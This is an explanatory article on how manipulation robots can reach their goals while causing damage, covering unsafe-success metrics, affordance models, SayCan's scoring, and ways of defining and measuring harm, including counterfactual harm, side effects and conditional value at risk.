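# Risk awareness in robot manipulation: how robots learn which interactions with objects cause harm

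## How a robot can finish its task and still do damage

Robot manipulation covers grasping, carrying, pushing, pouring and other ways robots handle objects. *A Survey of Embodied Learning for Object-Centric Robotic Manipulation* (Zheng, Yao et al., 2024) describes the typical system as an arm with cameras, a gripper and software that turns sensor data into control signals. Increasingly, that software is a policy, which is a learned rule that maps what the robot senses, and any instruction it receives, to its next action. Risk awareness is a policy's ability to account for possible harm when choosing actions. Harm here means an outcome that leaves a person, an object or the robot worse off in a way the task did not call for. If someone asks a robot to slice a loaf of bread and bring it to the table, crushing the loaf on the way is harm, but slicing it is not.

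Suppose someone tells such a robot to put a cup of coffee next to a laptop. The cup is to the left of the laptop, the only free space on the desk is to the right, and the shortest path there crosses over the keyboard. The robot takes that path. Usually nothing spills and nobody notices a problem. But if the grip slips a little or the arm brakes too hard, the robot can spill coffee into the keyboard and still put the cup next to the laptop as instructed.

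### Unsafe success

Most tests of manipulation would pass both runs. They check only the final arrangement of objects, for example whether the cup stands upright within some distance of the laptop. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a run an "unsafe success" if it reaches the goal but does harm, or breaks a safety condition, on the way or afterwards. A safe success reaches the goal with no safety violation.

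For each run, let S be 1 if the robot reached the goal and 0 otherwise, and let V be 1 if it violated the safety condition and 0 otherwise. A run is a safe success when S(1 − V) = 1 and an unsafe success when S × V = 1. Averaged over many runs, the ordinary success rate is the sum of the safe and unsafe success rates. A policy can therefore rise in a ranking by success rate through unsafe successes alone. Counting only violations is also inadequate, because a robot that never moves commits very few. Luo and colleagues ran simulated tests on tasks they built to contain a hazard, and about 71% of the runs that reached the goal under a plain instruction were unsafe.

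A check that only tests whether the goal was reached can miss harm done at any point in a run. In one task, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate while a white bottle rests on the can. If the robot lifts the can with the bottle still on it, the bottle falls, but the can reaches the plate and the check passes. The robot should have moved the bottle first. In another task, the robot drops an orange onto a plate from too high. The orange satisfies the goal when it touches the plate, then bounces or rolls away. To catch such cases, the simulation continues for five seconds after the goal condition is first met.

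If a robot carries an open cup over a laptop and nothing spills, whether the run counts as an unsafe success depends on the safety condition. The run is safe if the condition is "no liquid on the laptop" but unsafe if it is "no open cup above the laptop". The stricter condition is preferable in one respect, because a run that spills and one that doesn't may follow the same path, and a test based on outcome alone would partly measure luck. But a strict condition can also classify harmless behaviour as unsafe, such as carrying an empty cup. The usefulness of an unsafe-success count therefore depends on how well people choose the condition.

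### How a robot learns a policy

In robot learning, the state is the full situation at one moment, including the positions and speeds of the arm, the cup and the laptop, and how full the cup is. The robot's sensors usually give it only part of the state. For example, a camera at the wrong angle may show the outside of the cup but not the coffee inside. An action is a command to the motors. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. In Luo and colleagues' set-up, the policy issues 15 actions a second, each consisting of seven target joint positions and one open-or-close command for the gripper. The reward is a number that measures how well the task is going.

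In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, and training adjusts its policy to increase the expected total reward. The total usually discounts later rewards, taking the form r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1. Discounting encourages the robot to finish quickly, which is enough by itself to make it carry coffee over a laptop. Suppose the only reward is 1 for delivering the cup, γ is 0.99, the direct path over the laptop takes 40 steps and a detour around it takes 60. Training will favour the direct path, which is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, over the detour, which is worth 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. Spilling coffee on the laptop doesn't change these values, because the robot still gets the full reward when the cup arrives.

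Imitation learning instead trains a policy to act like people who demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot themselves. Careful demonstrators will probably carry the cup around the laptop, and the policy may copy this detour, which is an advantage over training with a reward for delivery alone. But careful demonstrators also spill very little, so the recordings contain the detour and hardly ever the accident it prevents. If the laptop later stands somewhere unlike anything in the recordings, they provide little guidance for the policy.

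Much of this training and testing happens in simulators, programs that compute how objects move and collide. Robots can break simulated objects without doing real damage, and a simulator can provide exact positions and contact forces that are hard for a real robot to measure. But a simulator can also leave out what causes the damage. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores policies in two widely used simulated test suites. Fan, Xu and colleagues note that detecting actual fluid spills would need additional signals, so they instead set a 15° limit on how far an object may tilt while the robot carries it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their own simulator does not fully capture material damage, deformation, sensor noise or touch.

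Current systems build on large models trained on images and text. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so a person can show it the desk and ask what might go wrong. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motions. A world model learns to predict what the robot would observe after a given action, such as the next frame from its wrist camera. Some recent systems combine a policy with a world model. For example, NVIDIA's DreamZero predicts future images and actions together.

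That difference in design could, in theory, affect safety. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues on its blog that VLA models map observations directly to motor commands and have no explicit understanding of what happens next. AWS has an interest in promoting the newer designs, and its argument is weaker than it seems, because a network trained only to output motions may still have learned what those motions tend to cause. An explicit forecast doesn't guarantee careful behaviour either. The four policies that Luo and colleagues tested included both designs, and all four produced unsafe successes.

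### Why avoiding collisions is not enough

Forbidding collisions prevents much of the damage a robot could do when it only drives around a building, but a gripper has to touch objects to move them. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of robot task and rates physical contact as typically absent from navigation but central to manipulation. To put a cup on a desk, a robot has to press on the cup hard enough to hold it and then set it down, and both of these are collisions in the geometric sense.

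The robot has to tell wanted contact from harmful contact, and a list of forbidden objects is not enough for this. In SafeStage, the gripper must touch the object it is supposed to move, but once gripped, that object must not knock against a protected neighbour. Even a fixed list of forbidden pairs would fail. Luo and colleagues give the example of placing a hammer in a bin that already holds something fragile. Whether that is safe depends on the hammer's path, its clearance, any contact that results and where everything comes to rest. Force also matters, because the same bottle and shelf touch whether the robot sets the bottle down or slams it into the shelf.

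What counts as a violation depends on the task. A bottle tilted while being carried may be about to spill, but a robot has to tilt a bottle to put it into a wine rack. Fan and colleagues handle this by switching off the tilt rule for tasks that require tilting, which they acknowledge is crude. Each rule covers a whole run, so switching one off for one phase can hide a violation in another, such as carrying the bottle carelessly on the way to the rack.

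A robot can also damage something that neither it nor the object it holds ever touches. For example, it may carry an open cup of coffee ten centimetres above a keyboard. A collision checker would approve the path, but coffee could spill onto the keyboard and damage it. The danger comes from having an open container above electronics, though neither object is dangerous by itself on an ordinary desk. A condition or relation like this, which can lead to harm, is called a hazard.

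Kim and colleagues therefore define safety broadly, so that it rules out physical harm, broken constraints, and states from which the robot can no longer complete or repair the task. They also point out that an early error may not cause a failure until a later contact. For example, a loose grasp on the cup may cause no trouble until the arm has to brake.

Scoring these distinctions is much easier than acting on them. SafeStage's automatic judges read object positions, contacts and supports directly from the simulator. The policies they judge have only camera images, the instruction and what the robot senses about its own body.

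### Where learned policies handle objects today

Learned policies already handle other people's goods, mostly at work sites. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, supplies the model that the robot maker Ultra uses to pack customer orders in warehouses. According to Physical Intelligence, one of Ultra's robots worked a full shift at a customer's site at 96.4% autonomy. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a test version of a service that lets outside developers adapt the company's latest models to their own robots. Such policies will presumably handle many objects that their makers never tested them on.

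Food service has begun to use them too. In June, *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) reported on R-noid, a wheeled robot that packs orders and loads boxes using Physical Intelligence's AI. Two days later, *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article, reported nearly 40 in commercial use, with about a dozen customers. One of the robots loads food into delivery robots and helps staff pack orders at a golf course in New York.

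Robots are further behind in homes. In September 2026, the Californian company Figure published results from trials of its humanoid robots in 30 homes they had not seen before. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and they completed 56% of the trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Figure ran these trials itself, and they did not involve ordinary customer use. Selected San Francisco residents can already book humanoid cleaners from the startup Tau Robotics for $30 an hour, but a person operates each robot remotely with help from AI (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*), so the service is weak evidence of what a policy can do alone.

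The companies' headline figures concern autonomy and completion. A shift at 96.4% autonomy is compatible with no damaged parcels or with a dozen.

### Three possible causes

When a robot spills coffee into a keyboard, its policy may have lacked a usable internal prediction that an open cup can spill and that liquid ruins a laptop. A policy trained on empty simulated cups has had little chance to learn this. If the missing prediction is the main cause, the solution is more experience of what objects do, or a model that already has such knowledge, such as a VLM.

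The robot may also have been able to predict the damage, but training gave it no reason to avoid that damage. The delivery reward above has this flaw. The usual fix is to add a cost, a number that penalizes the policy for effort, damage or a broken safety rule and is kept separate from the task reward. The cost must be large enough to change the policy's choice. In the example, the direct path scores about 0.12 higher than the detour. If one carry in a hundred ends in a spill, the penalty for a spill must exceed about 12, twelve times the reward for delivering the coffee, before the detour scores higher.

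A robot may also fail to move safely even when its policy predicts the damage and training has penalized that damage enough. The policy might score the detour higher, yet the robot might be unable to steer a full cup around the screen without tilting it. Better predictions and larger penalties would then do little, and the robot would need better control or a separate module that corrects its actions.

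The three causes are hard to tell apart by watching the robot, since all of them end with the same wet keyboard, and one can produce another. For example, a policy that is never penalised for spills has little reason to learn to predict them. One way to test for missing knowledge is to supply it and see whether behaviour improves. Luo and colleagues did something close to this by adding the specific hazard to the instruction, for example telling the robot that the bottle rested on the can and that it had to move the bottle first. The policies completed fewer tasks, and their rate of safe success fell. This suggests that a missing fact about the scene was not the whole problem. The result fits the third cause, although the policies may also have failed to use an instruction that was longer and more complicated than the ones they were trained on.

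## What an object affords, and why that bears on safety

To predict that an open cup can spill, a robot needs to know what will happen if its arm moves the cup in a particular way, not just the cup's shape and weight. Roboticists study this knowledge using the concept of "affordance", a term they took from psychology. An affordance is what an object allows a particular agent to do in a particular situation, together with the effects of doing it.

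### For good or ill

The American psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a 1979 book chapter, he defined the affordances of the environment as what it offers an animal, "what it provides or furnishes, either for good or ill". Affordances depend on the animal as well as the environment. A flat, rigid surface affords sitting if it is at knee height, which is lower for a child than for an adult. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one.

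Many of Gibson's examples involve danger. The brink of a cliff affords walking along on one side and falling off on the other. A metal object of moderate size affords grasping, but if it carries an electric current it also affords a shock. Gibson called these benefits and dangers positive and negative affordances, and held that they do not change as the observer's needs change. A postbox affords posting a letter even to someone who has no letter to post. By the same reasoning, a cup of coffee affords spilling even if the robot's task has nothing to do with liquids.

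Psychologists continued to study how people respond to dangerous objects. *Stable and variable affordances are both automatic and flexible* describes experiments in which children and adults took longer to classify pictures of dangerous objects than pictures of neutral ones. *Keep Away from Danger* uses the term "aversive affordances" for the way dangerous objects tend to make people avoid them.

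Robotics research has mostly focused on the beneficial actions that objects afford, rather than the harmful ones. *Visual Affordance Prediction* (2025), a survey, defines affordances as the potential actions that objects offer an agent. It mentions harm as something that makes prediction harder when robots work with people. According to *GPT-4V(ision) for Robotics* (2023), roboticists often use the word for the actions a robot can execute and the space in which it can do so. *Afford-VLA* (2026) uses affordances to guide the motions of a VLA model. It warns that wrong predictions could lead to unsafe behaviour, but leaves this to be addressed at deployment through safety constraints, monitoring and human oversight. Exceptions include *Contextual Affordances for Safe Exploration in Robotic Scenarios* (2024), which treats the consequences of an action as part of the concept.

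This narrowing is practical because a robot could make a vast number of movements at any moment, and most would achieve nothing. A list of what each object is good for shortens the search. Knowing that a mug can also fall off a shelf doesn't help the robot find a way to pick it up.

### Objects, actions and effects

In *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents*, Ardón, Pairet and colleagues (2021) reviewed how roboticists use the concept of affordance and found that the formal definitions share three elements: a target object, an action on that object and the effect of the action. The effect can be harmful, as when the object falls or breaks. Whether a robot learns about harmful effects depends on which actions it tries and which effects it records.

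In *Learning Relational Affordance Models for Robots in Multi-Object Manipulation Tasks*, Moldovan, Moreno and colleagues (2012) had a humanoid robot called iCub push, tap and grasp objects, mostly in simulation. The robot measured the objects' positions before and after each action. From these measurements it learned a Bayesian network, which is a graph showing which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each dependence. The robot can use this network to predict the effect of an action, infer which action produced an effect, or choose an object that suits a task.

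For safety, the important quantity is P(effect | object, action), the probability of an effect given the object and the action. If the robot has complete records, the standard estimate is a simple proportion:

P(e | o, a) ≈ N(o, a, e) / N(o, a)

Here N(o, a) is the number of times the robot performed action a on an object of type o, and N(o, a, e) is the number of those trials that ended in effect e.

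The table below shows the probabilities that Moldovan and colleagues give for how far an object moves when the robot pushes it. They sorted distances into four levels, with boundaries at 1, 3 and 5 cm in their tests. The last two columns add an invented case in which the object is a glass that falls if it moves further than the free space behind it on the table.

| Distance moved | Probability after a push | Glass with 5 cm of table behind it | Glass with 3 cm of table behind it |
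|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 0.03 | stays | stays |
| 1 to 3 cm | 0.22 | stays | stays |
| 3 to 5 cm | 0.25 | stays | falls |
| Over 5 cm | 0.50 | falls | falls |
| Chance of a fall | | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Suppose the task is to push the glass at least 3 cm. The push succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75. If the glass is only 3 cm from the table edge it is pushed toward, it also falls with probability 0.75. The model gives the correct probability for both outcomes but does not label the fall as bad.

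The model also leaves out effects that the robot didn't record. Moldovan and colleagues recorded how far objects moved, in what direction, and whether they touched, so a glass that cracked without moving would look unaffected. In *Relational Affordances for Multiple-Object Manipulation*, Moldovan, Moreno and colleagues (2017) later pointed out that a robot concerned only with objects on a table can remove any that fall off from its model. That is sensible for planning an arrangement, but it means the model would no longer include a glass that fell and broke.

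Rare effects are another problem. Suppose one push in a thousand cracks a glass and the robot makes 600 trial pushes, about as many trials as the 2012 study ran with pairs of objects. The chance that it never sees a crack is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. If it sees none, the simple proportion gives a zero probability of cracking the glass.

### Several objects at once

A model of single objects misses much of the harm a robot can do, because moving one object often moves another. For example, a robot that picks up a fork may also shift the knife beside it. Moldovan and colleagues call a model that covers such cases a relational affordance model. Their 2012 version added the distance and direction between two objects to its list of properties, and added contact between them to its list of effects.

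An ordinary Bayesian network needs a new version whenever the number of objects changes, and theirs for six objects already had 65 nodes. They instead wrote the learned probabilities as rules with placeholders for the objects. For example, if the robot pushes object X and object Y is far away, Y barely moves. The robot could learn such rules from one or two objects and apply them to a table with many.

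The model was tested on 200 trials with six objects. Given the objects and the effects, it had to identify the action and the object that the robot had acted on. It got both right in 58% of trials, compared with 67% for a network trained specifically on six objects. There were nine possible combinations, so random guessing would have scored about 11%. When the model chose wrongly, its action still produced about two thirds of the desired effects, which the paper calls "sometimes a good compromise". Whether that is acceptable for safety depends on what happens in the remaining third, since an action that puts five objects in the right place and knocks the sixth off the table would still score well on this measure.

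Moldovan and colleagues conclude that the interactions that matter are between pairs of objects, and that any further influence from three or more is negligible. This is plausible for blocks spread out on a table, but less so for objects that hold each other up. A board resting on three cans may stay up when the robot removes one can and fall when it removes a second, and no single pair of objects determines whether it falls.

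The researchers also wrote a rule into the model that the robot should not grasp an object with another close beside it, because the second object would get in the way of the hand. The robot did not learn this rule from accidents. The rule may also protect the second object, but that was not its purpose.

### Affordances in reinforcement learning

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, define affordances for reinforcement learning, starting from the intent of an action, which is the outcome it should have. For an action a, the intent Iₐ assigns to each state s a desired probability distribution over next states. The actual distribution is P(· | s, a). The action satisfies its intent to degree ε in state s if

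d(Iₐ(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The affordance is then the set of all state-action pairs that satisfy this condition. On a grid, for instance, "move left" belongs to the set everywhere except in the squares next to the left wall.

Suppose the intent is that the coffee cup ends up next to the laptop with everything else unchanged, and the robot achieves this with probability 0.95. The desired distribution puts probability 1 on that outcome, so d is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. If ε is 0.1, the situation affords the action. In the other 5% of runs, the cup may end up slightly out of place or coffee may end up in the keyboard, and d is 0.05 in both cases. If the intent covers only the position of the cup, a spill doesn't count as a failure.

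Khetarpal and colleagues deliberately exclude desirability from affordances. They write that a coffee machine affords making coffee even if the agent has an upset stomach or has to sleep soon. They want the same affordances to be usable in tasks with different rewards, and they rely on the reward to determine which afforded actions are worth taking. This works if the reward accounts for harm.

Their guarantees have the same limitation. They prove that a robot that plans as if every action had its intended outcome loses at most 2εγRₘₐₓ/(1 − γ)² in total reward, where ε is now the largest mismatch between intended and actual outcomes and Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward for one step. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and Rₘₐₓ = 1, the loss is at most 1.8 out of a possible total of 10. But the bound covers only lost reward, so if the reward ignores the laptop, a policy can stay well within the bound and still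 ruin the laptop. Later work also judges affordances by whether an action completes an intent. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025), for example, asks a model to write code that selects actions this way.

### SayCan's affordance score

Google's SayCan system turns affordance into a single number that a robot uses to choose its next step. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) used a language model to direct a robot in a kitchen. The model could infer that a sponge helps with a spill, but not whether the robot could currently pick one up. The researchers therefore gave the robot a library of short skills, each with a text label such as "pick up the sponge", and scored every skill in two ways.

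The language model estimates p(ℓ | i), the probability that the skill with label ℓ is a useful next step for instruction i. A second model estimates the affordance score p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the robot will complete the skill from its current state s. The system multiplies the two probabilities, runs the skill with the highest product, and repeats until the best choice is "done".

The affordance score comes from a value function, which predicts the total reward the robot can expect from a given state. In SayCan, the reward is 1 if the skill succeeds and 0 if it fails, so without discounting, the expected reward equals the probability of success. Three people watched a video of each real run, and the run counted as a success if two of them agreed that the robot had done what the label said.

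SayCan's affordance score makes the robot more competent. Of 101 instructions given in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% and successfully carried out 74%. Without the score, it chose a correct sequence for 67%.

But the product has no term for harm. Suppose someone tells the robot to clear the table, where the can has a bottle resting on it. The language model might give "pick up the can" and "pick up the bottle" 0.5 each. If the affordance scores are 0.9 for the can and 0.7 for the bottle, the products are 0.45 and 0.35, so the robot lifts the can first and the bottle falls. An automatic goal check would still call this a success, and so could people who were asked only whether the robot picked up the can.

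The language model could in principle prevent this by giving dangerous steps a low score, but in SayCan it worked from text and could not see that the bottle was on the can. Google Research's *Towards Helpful Robots* lists as a safety benefit that the language model can only choose from responses people selected in advance. This keeps out skills that are always dangerous, but it doesn't help with "pick up the can", which belongs in any useful skill library and is harmful only in some scenes.

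Both SayCan's score and the definition by Khetarpal and colleagues measure whether an action works, and leave out whether the robot should do it.

### Property, affordance, feasibility and permission

A person can measure an object's physical properties, such as mass or temperature, without considering the robot. An affordance depends on both the object and the robot. A 10 kg box affords lifting to a strong arm, but a light mobile robot may tip over trying to lift it.

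Feasibility, a narrower idea than affordance, is whether the robot can carry out an action now, regardless of what else the action would cause. In the 2017 model by Moldovan and colleagues, for example, a push is "applicable" if the object is within the arm's reach. Permission is whether the robot should act, which depends on people's purposes and rules as well as on physics.

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Act Properly*, tried to capture these differences in training data. They asked annotators to mark objects in 10,000 photographs that would normally allow sitting, running or grasping but did not in that scene. The annotators also wrote an explanation and a likely consequence, and chose between five reasons: the object no longer works, something blocks the action, it would be socially awkward, it is forbidden, or it would hurt someone. For example, a robot could grasp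 a purse that a woman in the picture is holding, but the label is "socially forbidden".

Such exceptions were common. About 23% of the images had at least one exception for grasping, and 13% of the objects of normally graspable types were exceptions. These figures combine all five reasons for exceptions, so they don't show how often grasping was dangerous. But they suggest that a robot will often be wrong if it learns only what each type of object usually allows.

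Danger and prohibition are both reasons not to act, but a robot should distinguish them. Judging danger means predicting effects, and a robot could learn from handling pans that a hot one melts plastic, but it couldn't learn who owns a purse from handling purses. *Visual Affordance and Function Understanding* (2018) includes prohibition in the concept of affordance, giving the example of opening a lady's bag on the next chair. If a robot combines danger and prohibition into one score, it can't tell from that score whether to look for a gentler movement or ask the owner.

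### Four hard cases

A knife affords cutting to a person who holds it by the handle and injury to one who holds it by the blade. A steel gripper can hold the blade without injury, and that may be the better grip for handing the knife to someone handle first. The danger of holding the blade therefore depends on the holder as well as the knife. Computer-vision systems often assign each verb a single region of the image. *AffordanceLLM* (2024) reports that its model picked the handle for "cut with", while the dataset's answer was the blade, and counts this as a failure on an ambiguous question. A robot needs to know both where to hold the knife and which part will cut.

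A metal cup fits in a microwave, the robot's arm can reach, and a policy that has practised putting cups into appliances would probably succeed. Placing the cup inside does no damage, but running the oven may cause sparks or a fire, so a model that predicts only the effects of the placement will miss the danger. If the instruction is to heat the cup, no path makes the task safe, and the robot should refuse. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) separates hazards of this kind, which are inherent in the task, from those that a better path avoids. The robot has no such reason to refuse if someone only wants to store the cup in an unplugged microwave.

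The can that holds up a bottle is a problem for any model that treats objects one at a time. Lifting the can is feasible, and it is harmful only because the can supports the bottle. Even the relational model from 2012 would need an addition, because it records the distance and direction between objects but not whether one supports the other. Once the robot has moved the bottle, the can affords safe lifting, although the can hasn't changed.

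Gibson argued that people can usually see the basic affordances of things directly, but acknowledged that some dangers are hidden, such as acid that looks like water. Similarly, an opaque mug may look the same from the side whether it is empty or full. A model that sees only the side has to make the same prediction for both. Suppose 30% of the mugs in its training data were full, and a certain tilt spills 90% of full mugs. Its best prediction is a spill probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is right on average but too high for the empty mug and far too low for the full one. More training on the same views wouldn't help, so the robot has to look from above or feel the weight.

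### Is ignorance of affordance the cause?

Song, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Rearrange with Physics-Inspired Risk Awareness*, claim that a large part of risky behaviour comes from interacting with objects "in ignorance of affordance". They state this in a single sentence as the motivation for a training method. To support the view that robots do harm because they lack knowledge, the claim seems to need three premises:

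1. A large part of a robot's risky behaviour occurs when it interacts with objects.
2. In much of that behaviour, the robot doesn't know what the objects afford.
3. If it did know, it would behave more safely.

The first premise, that many risks arise from the physical process of interaction, is the easiest to accept. It is all that Song and colleagues assert in their slides for a workshop talk on the same work. *SafeCasa* (2026), a dataset of safe and unsafe household manipulation, gives it some support, since most of the unsafe runs its makers analysed involved drops or collisions. One objection is that some harm comes from the request itself, as when someone tells a robot to heat a metal cup. But the premise is probably true for a robot whose job is to handle objects.

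The second premise is harder to establish, because a drop or a collision, like the coffee in the keyboard, doesn't reveal what the policy had learned. The robot may have learned that full mugs spill but failed to detect that this one is full. One can call that ignorance of affordance, since the full mug does afford spilling, but the robot needs a better view of the mug, not more knowledge about mugs. Song and colleagues' method has a related gap, because it trains for awareness of mass and friction, which are physical properties. Knowing a box's weight is little help in judging the risk of pushing it without also knowing the robot's strength and what stands behind the box.

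The third premise is the weakest, because a policy may predict a harmful effect and not avoid it. In the table above, a robot could correctly predict that a push has a 0.75 probability of knocking the glass over the edge and push anyway, because its reward depends only on moving the glass 3 cm. More accurate predictions would not change its choice. If the robot were rewarded for clearing the table quickly, the same predictions could help it choose pushes that send glasses over the edge.

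Song and colleagues' solution fits this objection. They add a physics-inspired term to the reward, which changes what training optimizes for. If missing knowledge were the only problem, supplying it should have been enough.

They could reply that the policy gains the knowledge through the reward, since it is unlikely to learn about effects that don't change its reward. Their abstract describes the reward as encouraging the policy to discern different masses. On this reading, the policy does lack knowledge of mass, but because its reward ignored the consequences. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving every policy the mass of each object as an input and varying only the penalty. If the policies without a penalty still pushed heavy boxes as readily as light ones, ignorance of mass could not be the reason.

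A robot still needs to know what objects afford in order to be selectively careful, although that knowledge alone doesn't make it careful. For example, a penalty for spilling can't make a policy treat full and empty mugs differently if the policy can't tell them apart. The policy can only carry every mug slowly or spill some of the time.

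## What counts as harm, and how risk is measured

To penalise a robot for harm, someone must first decide which outcomes count as harm and how bad each one is. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), an international standard for machine designers usually cited as ISO 12100, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health", a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and risk as a "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm" and how severe that harm is.

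A kettle of boiling water is a hazard even in an empty kitchen. If a child walks in while a robot is carrying the kettle, the child is exposed to the hazard, which ISO calls a hazardous situation. The harm would be a scald, and the risk depends on how likely and how severe the scald would be. The robot can reduce the risk by keeping away from the child, even though the water stays just as hot.

ISO's definition of harm is too narrow for a robot that handles people's belongings. It excludes damage to property, domestic animals and the environment, so spilling coffee on a keyboard doesn't count as harm unless someone gets hurt. The broader definition, which also counts damage the task did not call for, whether to objects or to the robot, is compatible with ISO's definitions of hazard and risk but is harder to apply.

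### Eggs, boxes and bottles

Breaking an egg is harm if a robot drops it on the floor, but not if the robot cracks it to make an omelette. A sensor that detects only broken shells can't distinguish the two cases, so the robot needs to know the task as well as the physics. The task also limits how much damage is acceptable, since an omelette for one person doesn't require breaking a dozen eggs.

Suppose a robot stops a vase from sliding off a shelf by shoving a cardboard box against it, which scuffs the box. If the vase is worth 100 and the scuff costs 2, someone who owns both is 98 better off than if the robot had done nothing, and probably wouldn't call this harm. But if the box is a neighbour's parcel, the neighbour is 2 worse off, however much the vase was worth. So whether the robot did harm depends on whose gains and losses people add together.

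In a third case, a bottle is already toppling when the robot's elbow hits it. The bottle breaks, as it would have anyway. It is in worse condition than it was a second earlier, but no worse than if the robot had stayed still. Whether the robot did harm therefore depends on the baseline, the situation we compare the outcome with.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the scene before the robot acted. Under this baseline, the robot would be to blame for the bottle, but also for ice that melts while it tidies the kitchen.

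Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. They build on a widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off overall without it. Let U be the utility of an outcome, a number for how good it is for the person affected. If action a led to outcome y, the harm is

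h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action could have produced, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Because of the "max", an outcome adds to the harm only if it would have been better than the actual one. Suppose the broken bottle is a loss of 10 for its owner, and it would have fallen with probability 0.7 if the robot had stood still. The harm is then 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the bottle was certain to fall anyway, the harm is 0.

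Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected utility compared with the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any increase in harm for an equal increase in benefit.

They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is the same, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it. If survival is worth 1, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the second. Similarly, a robot could have two ways of steadying wobbly bottles that leave the same number broken, but only one of them breaks bottles that would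 have survived if left alone. A count of broken bottles would not distinguish the two.

Richens and colleagues make an agent averse to harm by subtracting λh from its utility, where h is the harm and λ is the extra weight given to it. With λ = 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7.

Nobody can observe both what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so outcome statistics alone don't determine the harm. The calculation also needs a causal model of how actions produce outcomes. A simulator can serve as one, because researchers can restart a run from the same state, with the same random numbers, and substitute the default action. Outside a simulator, the robot would have to rely on its own predictions.

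People also have to choose the default action that the robot's behaviour is compared with. If the default is standing still, which seems natural for a robot, neglect doesn't count as harm. A robot that is asked to watch a pan and stands still while the food burns has taken the default action, so by this measure it has done no harm. For negligent medical decisions, Richens and colleagues suggest comparing with a standard clinical policy. The equivalent for a robot might be what a competent helper would have done, which in this case is turn off the hob. The choice of default depends on what people think the robot owes them.

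Some philosophers reject the comparative account because it gives counter-intuitive results. Suppose a person is about to knock over a bottle, and the robot knocks it over a moment earlier and breaks it. Under this account the robot has done no harm, because the bottle would have broken even if the robot had stood still. Richens and colleagues argue that formal causal analysis can resolve the problematic cases, and they offer a version of their measure that accounts for the causal path from an action to its outcome.

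### Side effects and reversibility

AI researchers often call unintended damage "negative side effects". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) classes these among the accidents caused by the wrong objective function, such as one that rewards only delivering coffee. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that complex environments contain so many kinds of "vases" that designers are unlikely to write a penalty for every one.

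One response is to penalise every change that the task doesn't require. But most side effects, such as moving a chair a few centimetres, are harmless, and a robot that avoided them all would get little done. The penalty also needs a suitable baseline. If it measures changes from the original scene, the robot has a reason to undo changes that people made.

Another response is to penalise only changes that the robot can't reverse, so that nobody needs to list everything valuable in the room. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes a test of this kind from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments. The agent must get from one place to another without putting its surroundings into an irreversible state.

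Irreversibility is an imperfect measure of harm, however. Cracking an egg for an omelette and tearing open a parcel for its owner are both irreversible, but someone wants them done. A burn may be serious even if it heals completely. It also matters who can reverse the change. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that one agent may be able to undo another's side effects. For example, a person can mop up water that a one-armed robot can't, but this takes the person's time.

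Regulators give reversibility a smaller role, as one factor in how severe a harm is. According to the UK product-safety regulator OPSS, guidelines for the EU's alert system for dangerous products sort injuries into four severity categories, based partly on whether and how fully the victim can recover.

### Average losses and worst losses

Once each harm has a number for its severity, the usual way to account for probability is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add the results. The sum is the expected cost.

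Suppose a robot can carry a cup along two routes. Route A passes over a laptop and has a 2% chance of a loss of 1,500. Route B passes close to cheap glasses and has a 60% chance of a loss of 50. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,500 = 30 for A and 0.6 × 50 = 30 for B. A robot that minimises expected loss rates the two routes equally, even if it predicts both losses perfectly and its training penalised both in full.

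Many people would prefer to risk the glasses. One measure that captures this preference is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.05, the worst 5% of runs on route A consist of the 2% that lose 1,500 and another 3% that lose nothing, so their average loss is (0.02 × 1,500) / 0.05 = 600. On route B, every run in the worst 5% loses 50, so the average is 50.

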